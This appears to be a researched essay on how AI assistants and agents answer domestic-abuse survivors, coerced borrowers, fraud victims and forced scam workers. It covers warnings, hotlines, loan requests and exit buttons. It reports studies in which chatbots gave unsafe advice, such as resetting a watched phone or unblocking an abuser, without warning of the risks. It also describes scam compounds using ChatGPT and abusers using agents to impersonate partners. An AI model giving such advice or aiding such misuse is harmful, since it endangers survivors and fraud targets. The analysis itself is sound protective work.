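GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are long out of date, but later models have made similar mistakes. In September 2025, for *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions from a Reddit forum about stalking to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ruth and HopeChat, another chatbot for survivors. They used the free public websites and added no instructions about safety, so the test is closer to what a survivor would experience.

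Researchers found damaging guidance in 49 of the 250 replies (19.6%), meaning advice that could increase danger or destroy evidence, such as resetting a phone without first considering who might notice. Claude, GPT-5 and Ruth, for example, suggested unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover old messages, without addressing the risk of renewed contact. The rate was 17.3% for relevant web pages found through Google, so a survivor who searched instead would not clearly have been safer.

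The 19.6% doesn't show that chatbots have improved since the earlier study. Tabassum and colleagues counted replies that recommended a risky step without considering the danger, while Prakash and colleagues marked a reply down if it was missing an important warning. The questions also differed, since a stalker may be a stranger.

Ruth again did poorly, and 44% of its replies didn't account for risks such as escalation. HopeChat seemed to make fewer unsafe recommendations, partly because it avoided specifics. More than half of its replies contained no substantive technical guidance, so a company can't judge a chatbot only by counting unsafe replies.

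*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, on 450 questions about privacy, safety and security. The models scored 82% on average, but most of the questions were not about abuse. On a question about removing spyware, most models gave the steps without acknowledging that sudden removal could trigger violence. On another question, about hiding a location from an abuser, one model suggested going to a shop in disguise and claimed that "abusers rarely go to stores midday".

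Newer models have since replaced these as well. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the current ones.

### What a safer reply contains

The assistant should mention early on, before the user types out her plans, that someone else may be able to read the conversation. NNEDV's *Chat with Survivors* (2019) advises services that run online chats to ask at the start whether anyone is monitoring the device, and then to offer safer ways to talk. A woman who opens a shelter's chat will expect that question. When a user has only asked an assistant about location sharing, a statement is better than a question because she doesn't have to answer it in front of anyone. The assistant could write, "Anyone who can open this phone or account may be able to read this chat," which is true for every user and doesn't mention abuse.

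If she has described being watched, the assistant can suggest a safer device. NNEDV's examples are a friend's phone or a computer at a library, school or work. She shouldn't sign in there to the account she uses at home, because the new chat would appear in the history her partner can open. She may also be wise to keep using her own phone for ordinary things, since he could notice if she suddenly stopped.

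Warnings should be specific and come before the steps they apply to, because people often follow instructions as they read. "Changing this password will sign him out, and he may get an email about it" is more useful than "Remember to stay safe." *Responsibly Assisting Technology-Facilitated Abuse Survivor Support Ecosystem Stakeholders with Generative AI* reports early interviews for an assistant that Prakash and colleagues are developing for people who help survivors, such as tech clinic staff and lawyers. One interviewee wanted warnings such as "When you make a change here, this might alert the other person."

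An assistant should generally start with steps that the user can reverse and that the person watching is unlikely to notice. Tabassum and colleagues recommend this approach, with a warning before any step that is irreversible or visible. For example, viewing the list of devices signed in to an account doesn't lock anyone out, but removing a device does. The user could photograph the list with a device the other person can't access, since a screenshot might end up in a shared photo library. But if stalkerware is recording the screen, the person watching may see that the user opened the list. If the user is in immediate danger, getting away matters more than keeping evidence.

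The reply should be short enough to read in a hurry, which conflicts with how researchers score completeness. Prakash and colleagues found 45 kinds of error, many of them omissions, and a reply that avoided every omission would be far too long. Meiklejohn and colleagues, by contrast, take points off for more information or steps than the question calls for. An assistant can resolve this by first giving only what the user needs before their next step, and the rest when they ask. A test that scores only one reply might mark that as incomplete, so researchers should also test whole conversations.

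The reply should also tell her who can help in person. An advocate at a domestic violence service can help with safety planning. A tech clinic, where trained staff or volunteers help survivors secure their devices and accounts, can examine the phone. For most people an advocate is the more realistic suggestion, because there are very few tech clinics. Prakash and colleagues knew of only three in the United States, in New York, Seattle and Madison, and Tabassum and colleagues name one more.

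NNEDV's guide for advocates, *Artificial Intelligence & Victim Services*, warns that putting a survivor's story into a chatbot to draft a safety plan could breach her privacy or produce untrustworthy results. *Considerations of Using AI Chatbots*, from the domestic violence programme Next Step, adds that an abuser could see any plan she discusses with a chatbot. If her chat history contains a detailed plan, he could learn when she means to leave and where she is going. An assistant can explain the options and help her prepare questions for an advocate without writing down a date or an address.

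In *Ethical Implications of AI‐Driven Chatbots in Domestic Violence Support*, Mielismäki and Husso (2025) interviewed 25 survivors, professionals and criminal justice experts in Finland. They see chatbots as a way to help survivors reach services, because a chatbot can't fully assess a survivor's situation or build a support network around her. Only five of the interviewees were survivors, and none was under threat at the time. A woman who can't safely phone anyone might value a chatbot more than the interviewees did.

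Trial evidence that advocates help is limited. *Systematic Review of ED-based Intimate Partner Violence Intervention Research* describes a randomised trial in an emergency department, in which women who met an advocate improved no more than women who saw a social worker. But the social workers also assessed safety and connected women with local services, so we can't tell from the trial how either group would have done without help. The stronger reason to suggest an advocate is that she can ask questions over several meetings and notice when the danger changes.

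Finally, the decision has to stay with the user, because she knows how her partner reacted last time and the assistant doesn't. Survivors also have reasons to hesitate that an outsider may not think of. Women interviewed for *Australian women’s perspectives of routine enquiry into domestic violence* feared that their partner would retaliate if he found out they had told someone, and that child protection services would get involved. They didn't want to disclose the abuse until they were sure they would keep control of what happened next. An assistant that tells such a woman she must leave tonight could be wrong and is likely to lose her trust.

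### One unsafe answer, rewritten

One woman in the New York University and Wisconsin study wrote that her ex-husband was monitoring her phone, tablet and computers. He had got into her bank accounts and changed the passwords, and she couldn't afford new devices. She wanted to wipe whatever he was using.

The answer below is invented, but each piece of advice in it is typical of what the chatbots in the study recommended.

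> You can remove the spyware by backing up your phone and doing a factory reset. You can then change all your passwords, turn on two-factor authentication and use a VPN.

The advice is clear and short, and she could follow it in an afternoon. But her ex-husband would then lose access to everything at once, and the advice doesn't warn her that he might react. She would also erase the evidence, and if she restored her apps from the backup, she might put the spyware back. The VPN wouldn't help, and if she changed her passwords on a computer he was still monitoring, he could read the new ones.

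Here is a safer version.

> He may be able to read this chat, so if you can, it's safer to use a device he has never had access to, such as a library computer, without signing in to your usual accounts. Before you remove anything, it's worth considering how he might react, because he'll probably notice, and some people become more dangerous when they lose access. A reset can also destroy evidence. A domestic violence advocate can help you decide when it's safe and may know someone who can check your devices for free. If you decide to go ahead, a common order is to record what you've noticed, change your email and bank passwords from the safer device, and then reset the others without restoring apps from a backup. You know him best, so you can go at the pace that feels safe, and I can explain any of these steps.

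This answer is nearly five times as long as the unsafe one, but less than a quarter as long as Ruth's 692-word reply. It leaves out how to save her photos and set up new accounts, which she can ask about when she reaches those steps. It would need changing if she still lived with him, because he might find any notes she made.

The rewrite doesn't suit every question. If she had only asked how to reset a phone, a reply about dangerous ex-husbands would seem bizarre to most people who ask that, and it might put her in danger.

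### Giving safety information to everyone

Clinics have faced a similar problem, since many patients don't disclose violence when asked. Some clinics now give every patient brief information about abuse and where to find help, whether or not she discloses anything. This practice, called universal education, is part of an American training programme called CUES (Confidentiality, Universal Education + Empowerment, and Support).

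With this approach, a woman can get the information without admitting anything, and the clinic doesn't have to guess who needs it. She can also pass the information on to a friend.

Some of the best-documented trials concern ARCHES, a programme for family planning clinics that addresses partner violence and reproductive coercion, in which a partner interferes with a woman's decisions about contraception or pregnancy. During an ordinary contraception appointment, staff discuss these problems with patients, give them a chance to disclose abuse and offer a palm-sized booklet. The American trial, described in *Cluster randomized controlled trial protocol*, covered 25 clinics. A later paper, *Protocol for a matched-pair cluster control trial of ARCHES*, reports that the programme reduced reproductive coercion in the United States.

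Researchers then tested a version in Nairobi with 659 patients at six private clinics. According to *Effects of a clinic-based reproductive empowerment intervention on proximal outcomes*, awareness of services for survivors rose more among women who received ARCHES than among women who didn't, three and six months later. The six-month result was barely statistically significant. The researchers didn't assign the clinics at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

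In interviews for *Strategies to address reproductive coercion and intimate partner violence in Nairobi*, some patients said the programme had helped them recognise abuse for the first time. Patients and staff liked the booklet but disagreed about whether to involve male partners, partly because of safety concerns.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a few sentences of information make anyone safer. ARCHES also includes a trained staff member, questions about abuse and referrals, so we can't tell from the Nairobi trial which effects came from the booklet. People who know about a service may not use it. In the largest screening trial, a short video and a list of services didn't significantly reduce violence.

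Clinics can offer more privacy than an assistant can. *Safe Pregnancy intervention for intimate partner violence*, a Norwegian trial of a safety video, included only women who came to their appointment alone. A woman can also throw away a booklet before she goes home, but a chat stays in her account until someone deletes it.

An assistant could add a neutral warning to any reply about removing someone's access to a location, account or device, regardless of who asks. A line such as "The other person may be able to tell that you've done this" would help an abuse survivor as well as someone planning a surprise party.

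Suppose a million people ask how to stop sharing their location, and 1% of them have a partner who would punish them for it. A warning in every reply reaches all 10,000 of those people. If a detector decided who got the warning and caught 80% of them, it would miss 2,000 and wrongly flag many others. If the warning takes five seconds to read, it would take the other 990,000 people about 1,375 hours in total. These numbers are invented, but five seconds seems worth asking of each reader to warn 10,000 people about a real danger.

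People stop reading warnings they see every day, so the assistant should give one only when someone else can see a change the user makes, and it should describe what that person will see. For example, it should say "They may get a notification" only if the app sends one, because otherwise the warning is misleading.

A warning like this can also help an abuser. If he asks how to turn on location sharing on his wife's phone and the assistant mentions that she will get an alert, he learns what to hide from her. The assistant should therefore give the warning automatically for changes that remove someone's access, but not for changes that let one person start following another. An abuser would learn little from being told that a person who loses access might notice.

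### A hotline number on a watched screen

Many assistants and websites respond to signs of abuse by showing a hotline number. If an abusive partner sees the number on the user's screen, he could realize that she has been talking about him. He might then punish her or watch her more closely, which would make it harder for her to get help.

How much danger the phone number adds depends on what is already in the chat. If a user has written that her husband hits her, he will learn far more from her own words than from a phone number below them. Leaving it out would protect her very little and might keep her from getting the help she came for. But if she has only asked how to change a password, the number would be the only thing on the screen that points to abuse.

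The assistant should give a hotline to a user who has described abuse, unless she asks it not to. In replies to ordinary technical questions, it should leave the hotline out and give only a neutral warning that the other person may notice what she does. She can ask what might happen if she wants to know more, and the other person would find little in a routine warning to hold against her.

Some messages contain only ambiguous signs of control. For example, a woman may write only that her boyfriend gets annoyed when she turns off her location. The assistant could reply that it's fine to want some privacy, and that she can talk to someone confidentially if his reaction ever worries her. This lets her say more without the assistant calling him an abuser. A jealous boyfriend who read the reply might still object, but probably less than if he saw "domestic violence" in bold.

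The reply should also mention how to contact the hotline safely, because a call can leave a trace even if he never sees her chat with the assistant. The US Federal Trade Commission's *What Is Stalkerware?* lists phone calls, online chats and text messages as ways to reach the American hotline. A call may show up in the phone's call log and a text in her messages, and stalkerware can record all three. She would be safer using a borrowed phone. NNEDV also suggests agreeing on a code word with friends or family, so she can ask for help in a message that looks ordinary.

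NNEDV does print the hotline's number on its own website, in a banner above its press release *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (2025), next to a button for leaving the site quickly. The number reveals little there because the site's name already shows what the visitor was reading about. It could reveal more in an assistant's reply to someone who only asked about passwords. In the same banner, NNEDV suggests that visitors with a monitored device consider clearing their browser history. Clearing all of it can make a partner suspicious, though, so deleting one entry may be safer.

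If a user writes that the man monitoring her is reading the chat right now, the assistant shouldn't add a helpline number, a warning about abuse or a question about her safety, because he will read it too. It can briefly answer her practical question, if the answer is harmless, and leave her free to return to the subject when he has gone.

Nobody seems to have tested how often a hotline number in a chat leads to a call, or to a confrontation. Experimenting on women who are being watched would be too dangerous, but researchers could show different replies to survivors who are now safe and ask how their partner would have reacted to each one. They could also ask advocates how often clients mention that a partner found such a number. Until someone does this, companies have to use their judgement to weigh the risk of including a number against the risk of leaving it out, and they should ask survivors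 and advocates for help.

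## When the user is carrying out another person's orders

An assistant normally treats a typed instruction as the user's own wish. If a coerced user asks for a text telling her sister she can't come on Sunday, the assistant will assume she doesn't want to go, when her husband may have forbidden it.

The assistant should probably write the text anyway. If it refuses, the user's husband can dictate the message word for word, and he may blame her for the refusal. But a warm, fluent text won't worry her sister, whereas a stilted one in her own words might have worried her enough to call. The assistant can reduce that risk by keeping the message short and plain, without inventing a reason or adding how happy she is.

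She may get another chance to see her sister, but it is much harder to recover from obeying an order to borrow money, pay a fraudster or defraud a stranger.

### Borrowing on a partner's orders

Coerced debt is debt that an abuser runs up in someone's name without consent, or makes them take on through threats, pressure or deception. Scottish Women’s Aid's *It’s always there, like a shadow behind you*, published in May 2026, is the first Scottish research devoted to it. The 86 participants were survivors and advocacy workers, who described debts from loans and credit cards, and arrears on rent, council tax and energy bills. Leaving the abuser often didn't end the debts, because the women still had joint accounts and unpaid bills. Survivors also said that services disbelieved or blamed them, and a small number turned to loan sharks when they had no other options.

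These were interviews and discussions, so they can't show how common coerced debt is. *Filed away*, Richardson's 2026 report for the British debt charity StepChange, estimates that 1.6 million UK adults, about 3%, experienced it in the year to November 2024.

An identity check would catch an abuser who forges an application, but often the survivor applies herself. In *Describing Coerced Debt in Abusive Marriages*, Littwin, Adams and colleagues (2026) surveyed 187 women who had recently divorced an abusive husband. They found that 116 had coerced debts, averaging 4.4 each, and that pressure was a much more common cause than fraud. Both are common, though. According to Surviving Economic Abuse's *Statistics on coerced debt*, 56% of people who used a specialist British support line in 2022 said their partner had made them borrow or buy on credit, and 48% said he had built up debt in their name.

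A user's messages can give no sign that someone is pressuring her. Richardson's survey of 569 people with coerced debt found that 53% had faced emotional abuse such as blackmail or manipulation, and 12% had faced physical violence or threats of it. One woman was about to go on maternity leave when her partner told her she would have to return to work very quickly unless she took out a loan for him. She agreed because "I didn’t want to risk not spending time with my baby." If she had asked an assistant to compare loans, she would have sounded like any expectant mother planning her finances.

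Nearly half of the respondents (49%) did not immediately recognise what was happening as wrong. If an assistant had asked whether anyone was forcing them to borrow, many of them might honestly have answered "no". The survey is only a rough guide to partner abuse, because 46% of respondents said a family member was responsible, and people still living with an abuser were probably less likely to take part.

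If the assistant simply helps, she may be repaying the debt for years. Only 28% of Richardson's respondents, and 11% of the women, had got any of their coerced debt written off, though many had never tried. Missed payments can stay on a credit file for six years. StepChange notes that the UK Treasury has promised to tackle coerced debt's effect on credit files. In the United States, the federal consumer finance regulator took a first step in December 2024 towards treating debt taken on "without effective consent" as identity theft (National Consumer Law Center, 2025). A woman who signs tonight can't depend on either measure to free her from the debt.

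If the assistant refuses, she can still fill in the lender's form by hand with her partner beside her. She then gets the debt without a clear statement of what the loan will cost her, which is the one thing the assistant could have added.

Banks may already be turning down many such applications. *Banking records reveal characteristics of financial abuse* (Trendl, Sharp-Jeffs and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,428 women who had told Lloyds Banking Group about abuse with 15,602 similar customers. The survivors were more likely to apply for loans and credit cards in the years before they told the bank, but the researchers found no evidence that they were more likely to get them. If an assistant makes applying easier, a woman could therefore face a string of rejections, and an angry partner might push her towards a worse lender after each one.

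### Payments coached over the phone

In a coached payment, a fraudster persuades someone to send money and tells them what to say if the bank asks. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6332340*, a decision on a British couple's complaint about Santander, shows how well this can work. The bank's representative described the fraud they were caught in and mentioned that such fraudsters ask people to lie to their bank. But the couple trusted the fraudsters more than the bank, and Mrs B stuck to her false story.

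A victim in her position might ask an assistant to write to the bank saying that the payment is for building work. If the assistant treats this as an ordinary letter, it gives the fraudster a better lie than the victim could have written alone. It might also produce the supporting paperwork. *Combating romance fraud* (2025), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes a case in which a customer gave the bank fabricated documents to justify a payment.

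Refusing to write the victim's false explanation to her bank does little good by itself, because the fraudster can supply the wording. The assistant can also tell her what the Financial Ombudsman Service tells the public, that only fraudsters ask you to lie to your bank. This information might free her because she is acting on a false belief, whereas a woman whose husband threatens her already knows that she is being threatened. The fraudster on the phone won't see the warning unless she reads it out or is sharing her screen.

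She may not believe the explanation. Researchers at the consumer group Which? found that victims had often questioned the scammer or tried to run checks, but the scammer had persuaded them to dismiss their doubts. She may also be afraid, as one victim in the regulator's review had received threats of violence. Still, an explanation has little downside for her and is more likely to help than a well-written lie.

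### What banks have learned from questions and delays

Banks have dealt with coached customers for years, and they have far better data than AI companies. The Financial Conduct Authority examined 60 confirmed romance frauds at six firms. In 42% of cases, the victim gave the firm a misleading explanation, often under the fraudster's influence. One firm relied heavily on standard chat scripts, which led to missed opportunities and poor outcomes in nearly all of its cases. Every case ended in a loss, so the review can't show how often questions prevent one.

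Fraudsters can learn scripted questions in advance, which makes it easy to coach victims on the answers. Some questions also reveal the right answer to anyone who gets them wrong. Santander asked customers who were paying a Facebook Marketplace seller whether they had seen the item in person, and blocked the payment if they answered "no". BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software, published the results for December 2023 to mid-May 2024.

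| What the customer did | Payments |
|---|---|
| Said they had seen the item, and paid | 35,588 |
| Said they hadn't, and stopped | 1,899 |
| Said they hadn't, then changed the answer and paid | 7,950 |
| Changed the answer, paid and lost money to a scam | 240 |

About 81% of the customers Santander first blocked went back and, without needing to be coached, gave the answer that let them through. Only 3% of those who got through are known to have lost money to a scam. If the customers who stopped faced the same risk, the block saved about 57 of them and interrupted more than 1,800 honest purchases. Their risk may have been higher, since people who doubt a seller are probably more willing to stop.

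Other figures on warnings are harder to interpret. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reports that, over two months, the Australian bank's customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments after seeing an alert, but it doesn't report how much customers paid despite an alert. In a 2024 poll reported by Finextra, a third of UK adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator suggests that fewer, better-targeted warnings might work better, because warnings become less effective as people get used to them and tire of them.

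Bank staff did better when they went off the script. One sent a customer case studies of romance scams and called back later, when the customer had become suspicious too. Another firm made 11 calls over six weeks to break a fraudster's influence over a customer. But talking to a person doesn't always expose the fraud. One customer told bank staff that her partner in the military could only accept cryptocurrency sent to Iraq, and they failed to spot the fraud in four separate interventions.

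Since 30 October 2024, British banks have also been able to investigate a suspicious sterling payment within the UK by delaying it until the end of the fourth business day after the customer orders it. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets out the conditions. By the end of the business day after the order, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. An unusual payment isn't enough by itself. The bank can use the delay only to contact the payer, the police or others who can help it decide, and it must pay any interest or charges that the delay causes.

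Nobody seems to have measured how much these delays help. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR’s APP scam policies* (2026) found that comparable losses fell by about 21% after Britain made banks reimburse most victims, but the evaluation didn't cover the delay law. It also couldn't draw conclusions about long-running scams, because many victims hadn't reported them yet. This gap matters for romance fraud, where losses reached a record in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

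A delay probably works best when the pressure is short-lived. A caller who claims that the money will vanish within the hour will struggle to keep up the pressure if the bank holds it for four days. A man who has courted his victim online for six months can wait four days, or he may tell her to open an account elsewhere, as some fraudsters in the regulator's review did. A husband who is pressuring his wife can also wait, and he may shout at her during the delay.

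The British rules are also poorly suited to cases involving a controlling partner. The guidance doesn't mention coercion, and a man who openly demands money with threats hasn't necessarily been dishonest. The bank must also tell the payer why it has delayed the payment, normally including the grounds for its suspicion. This is sensible when a stranger on the phone is deceiving her, since the reason may change her mind. But if her husband reads her messages, she may have to explain to him why the bank suspects him.

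Banks also have evidence that an assistant usually lacks. UK Finance describes two customers who came back to their branch for another £15,000 after paying a roofing company £16,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. Staff called the police, who arrested two men. If the customers had stayed home and asked an assistant to make the second payment, it would have had no information about the van.

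### A chatbot in a scam compound

Some users are being forced to harm strangers. According to the Australian Institute of Criminology (2026), scam centres have spread across South-East Asia over the past decade, and traffickers force some of their workers to commit crimes. Fortune (2025) reports that hundreds of thousands of people are forced to work in these schemes, and that a typical worker sends messages for 12 to 16 hours a day.

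Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, told his story in a 2025 Reuters investigation carried by The Japan Times. A recruitment agency had promised him a job in Bangkok. He says kidnappers took him from the airport to KK Park, a guarded compound across the border in Myanmar, where he worked in a room with hundreds of other forced labourers. Many used the free version of ChatGPT to write messages that would draw Americans into fake cryptocurrency investments.

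OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes similar activity by a network of accounts that very probably originated in Cambodia. Users created dating profiles, translated messages to targets and forged documents. Some also kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI banned the accounts. It couldn't determine any individual's circumstances but acknowledged that people who conduct scams can be victims themselves.

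The same network of accounts can contain a captive's messages and his boss's notes on what to fine him. The boss is not a coerced user, and an assistant that calculates the fines for him helps run a system of forced labour. The worker's requests may look far more innocent. In an earlier case, OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025), the accounts mostly translated short comments between Urdu and English. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of romance-baiting scams, which use a fake relationship to sell a fake investment. They found that 87% of the labour is routine conversation that a model could take over. The popular safety filters they tested on such dialogues caught none of them.

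An assistant can't refuse to translate "Good morning, did you sleep well?" just because the sender might work in a scam compound. But it should refuse once the fraud is clear, for example when the user wants the woman he is courting to pay a fee to unlock her winnings. If it complies, a stranger may lose her savings to the people holding the worker, who stays captive either way.

This is still a harsh answer, because the worker may be punished for the refusal. OpenAI's evidence includes fines, and former captives from other compounds have described beatings for missing targets. The assistant can at least avoid making his position worse. A supervisor who reads "I can't help write this message" has no reason to blame the worker in particular, but "Are you being held against your will?" could look as though he had asked for help. The refusal also shouldn't end the conversation. If he later asks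 how to reach the Kenyan embassy, the assistant should answer him, even though his earlier messages were part of a fraud.

### Agents that act through someone's accounts

When a chatbot writes a loan application, someone still has to send it, but an agent can send it too. Some agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects.

In practice, such an agent's user is whoever holds the login. OpenAI's Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority based on the role it comes from, such as developer or user, so a message typed into a woman's account has a user's authority even if her husband typed it. OpenAI also wants its models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. This should catch misunderstandings, but not a husband who intends the action and confirms it when the agent asks.

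An abuser could have the agent resign from his wife's job in an email that sounds like her, because it can read what she has written. He could also order it to apply for credit, and if the lender sends a code to her inbox, the agent may be able to read that too. Littwin and colleagues found that pressure was much more common than fraud, but impersonating a wife used to take some effort. Agents could make fraud more common by letting an abuser borrow in her name without bullying her into it.

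Changes to her accounts raise a similar problem. Trendl and colleagues found that survivors reset their banking passwords more often than other customers, which could mean that abusers were taking control or that women were taking it back. An agent told to replace the recovery phone number on her email can't tell which of these it is helping with. If the new number is her husband's, he can later lock her out, so a company should treat this as a high-risk change even though it costs nothing and takes seconds.

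When the woman instructs the agent herself, the agent can remove her last chance to stop. Filling in a loan form by hand takes time, and the lender may show her a warning or ask what the money is for. An agent could click through all of this quickly. If the bank asks whether anyone has told her to make the payment, the agent might answer "no" because nothing in its instructions suggests otherwise. Agents should never answer such questions for the user. They should stop and show her the bank's exact words, because the bank wrote them for a person to read.

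### Five responses to one loan application

An agent connected to a woman's email and bank account in the UK might receive the message "Apply for a £5,000 loan from my bank and send the money to Mark." Mark is her husband. They may have agreed to buy a car, he may be standing behind her, or he may have typed the message himself.

The agent could comply, ask whether she is under pressure, delay everything for a day, narrow the action or refuse. To narrow it, the agent would find out what the loan costs and whether she is likely to get it, then leave her to submit the application and make the transfer. The table assumes that Mark is forcing her.

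| Response | Can it be undone? | Who bears the harm? | What does Mark see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Only partly. She can cancel the loan, but must repay money that Mark now has. | She owes £5,000 plus interest. | The money |
| Ask | The question commits her to nothing, but it and her answer stay in the chat. | She does, if he takes offence or her answer later counts against her. | A hint that the agent suspects him |
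| Delay | Yes, if she gets a moment alone to cancel. | She faces another day of pressure. | A waiting period, which looks suspicious if it isn't routine |
| Narrow | Yes, until she submits the form. | She does, if he makes her finish. | A quote and the remaining steps |
| Refuse | Yes, because nothing has happened. | She does, if he blames her. | A failed order |

Narrowing seems the best default. The agent can do this for everyone who asks for a loan, so it doesn't have to detect coercion, and Mark has no particular reason to feel accused. Many lenders offer an eligibility check that other lenders can't see, so this step needn't mark her credit file. The lender then deals with a person when it checks her identity and income.

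It also separates borrowing the money from giving it away. In the UK, a borrower can usually withdraw from a personal loan within 14 days by repaying the money with interest. Withdrawing after two weeks at 10% a year would cost her about £19 if the £5,000 is still in her account, but if Mark has spent it, she has to find the £5,000 as well. If an agent applies for the loan and transfers the money in one go, the right to withdraw loses most of its value.

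Narrowing won't stop Mark if he is determined. He can stand over her while she finishes the form, or finish it himself if he has her passwords. Narrowing mainly keeps the agent from making the abuse faster and easier.

Asking users whether someone is pressuring them can hurt them later, even though it looks like the most considerate response. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6265987*, a scammer had told Miss B to give Lloyds a false reason for her payments, and she denied that anyone else was involved. The ombudsman sympathised but wouldn't hold the bank responsible for her wrong answers. Similarly, if an agent asks a woman whether anyone is pressuring her and she types "no" because the person pressuring her is watching, a lender might later use that answer to argue that she borrowed freely. A duress signal agreed in advance could avoid this, but most users won't have one.

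The answer changes if Mark is a man she met online and has never seen. In a quarter of the romance frauds that the regulator reviewed, fraudsters got victims to raise money, including through new loans. This Mark can't see her screen unless she shares it, so the agent should ask how she knows him and explain why it is concerned. It could also hold the transfer for a day to give her time to talk to someone. If the agent doesn't know which Mark it is dealing with, asking "What's the loan for?" is a reasonable compromise, because lenders ask it routinely and it doesn't accuse anyone.

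Many people would resent even this much interference. An adult who asks for a loan has usually decided to borrow, and married people often give each other money. OpenAI's Model Spec aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe. Nobody knows what share of loan requests are coerced, but 3% of UK adults experience coerced debt in a year. If the same share of loan requests were coerced, an agent that refused every request would turn away 97 willing borrowers for every three coerced ones.

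A coerced woman's decision deserves respect too. She may have judged that £5,000 of debt is safer than a fight tonight, or that agreeing now will give her time to leave. An agent that overrules her takes away one of the few decisions she has left.

Richardson points out that apparent consent can come from fear or dependence rather than free choice. The argument from autonomy is also limited to what she does with her own money and credit, so it can't excuse a scam worker's harm to his targets. But the agent doesn't have to settle whether her consent is genuine, because it can respect her choice without carrying out every step for her. If she writes that Mark is making her borrow and that she wants to go ahead anyway, the agent can explain the 14-day limit, suggest keeping the money in her own account if that's safe, and leave the form ready for her to submit. If the message reads "Use my wife's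 details, she doesn't need to know", the agent should refuse because she hasn't made a choice.

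## Product features for people whose devices are not private

An abuser who has the user's password can read an assistant's reply later, however carefully it is worded. Only the company that makes the product can change what the abuser sees after signing in. Website and browser developers and phone companies have tried several ways to do this, and assistant developers could copy some of them. None hides everything, and a survivor who overestimates a feature may take a risk she would otherwise avoid.

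### Exit buttons

Many domestic abuse websites have a button that quickly replaces the page with something harmless. The button helps if somebody walks into the room, but does little against a partner who checks the device later.

British government services use a red button labelled "Exit this page". When a user presses it, the screen goes blank at once, so a slow connection doesn't leave the old page on display. The browser then loads the BBC Weather homepage. According to *Exit this page*, the government's instructions for developers, a user can also press the shift key three times within five seconds instead of clicking the button. But the old page stays in the browser's history. *Quick Exit Button*, from Ireland's human rights commission (IHREC), warns that anyone can return to a page left this way by pressing "back".

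*Exit this page fast with the Design System's new component* (Government Digital Service, 2023) describes how British designers tested a quick-exit button with people who had lived through domestic abuse. One version opened a second tab to cover the first, but users didn't notice the new tab and couldn't find their way back to the form they were filling in. Another version was meant to delete the last page from the browser's history. The designers dropped it because they couldn't make it work reliably in a service with many pages and it gave users a false sense of security.

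The designers also considered people who control a computer by voice, who might have to say "Click exit this page" in front of an abuser. They decided against a secret command such as "click BBC Weather", which would have sounded innocent, because a false label could confuse other assistive software and they would have had to publish instructions for the command. Users could instead have their software number the items on the page, then say the number for "Exit this page".

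Many exit buttons fail for simpler reasons. *Click Here to Exit* (Turk and Hutchings, 2023) examined exit mechanisms on 323 mobile and 404 desktop sites. Common problems included cookie notices that covered the button and buttons that disappeared when the user scrolled.

The Scottish Government's *Hide this page* reports that more than one in ten users of its domestic abuse pages pressed the button between April and June 2020. Some were probably just curious, so the figure doesn't show how many were in danger. Nobody seems to have measured how often a button prevents discovery. The Ministry of Justice's *Trauma informed design* (2023) says staff built an early version of their button during lockdown because they believed "something was always better than nothing". The test of history deletion suggests that a button may sometimes be worse than nothing, because a woman who thinks it has erased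 her browsing history may not take other precautions.

An exit button that only cleared an assistant's screen would leave the conversation at the top of the chat list. To be much use, the button would also have to remove the chat from the history and hide the preview that phones show when a user switches between apps. It should appear in every chat, because a button that appeared only in chats about abuse would identify them. NSW Design System's *Quick exit*, from the government of New South Wales, warns that adding the button to pages with no clear risk weakens it as a signal of risk. That matters on a government website, but a weaker signal may be safer in an assistant.

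### Temporary chats and hidden apps

A temporary chat stays out of the history, but the user usually has to choose it before typing. Private browsing has the same weakness. Snyder's *Request “Off the Record”* explains that people under stress forget to open a private window, so the browser records the visit. Others forget to close it, so their later browsing also goes unrecorded, and the abuser may notice the gap.

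Brave, the browser company where Snyder works, introduced an alternative in 2023. A website can mark itself as sensitive, and the browser then asks the user whether to visit it "off the record". If she agrees, the browser leaves the site out of her history and discards the site's stored data when she leaves. It records other sites as usual, so her history has no suspicious gap. Sahib's *Request-OTR Header* describes the feature as protection against someone with ordinary access to the device, such as a partner who says "Hand over your phone". It doesn't protect her from spyware, browser extensions or someone watching the network.

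If a user starts describing abuse in an ordinary chat, the assistant could offer to leave that chat out of her history and memory while keeping her other chats. Someone watching the screen could see the offer, so the company should word it neutrally and also make it for other private subjects, such as illness and debt. The assistant should also explain that the browser or phone may keep its own traces of the chat.

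When Brave proposed the feature as a web standard, Dennis (2023) asked in the discussion whether it might leave some people worse off. Someone might rely on it instead of opening a private window, which could also have kept the search that led her to the site out of her history. An assistant's offer poses the same risk if a user waits for it instead of starting a temporary chat.

Schinazi (2023) raised a different objection, that malicious websites could use the feature to erase traces of how they infected a computer. Abusers could use temporary chats in a similar way. A man could ask how to follow his wife, and she would find nothing in his history. A more serious problem is that the company may have deleted its own copy by the time her lawyer requests it as evidence. Temporary chats are probably still worth offering to everyone, since in a controlling relationship the woman's phone is usually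 the one that gets inspected.

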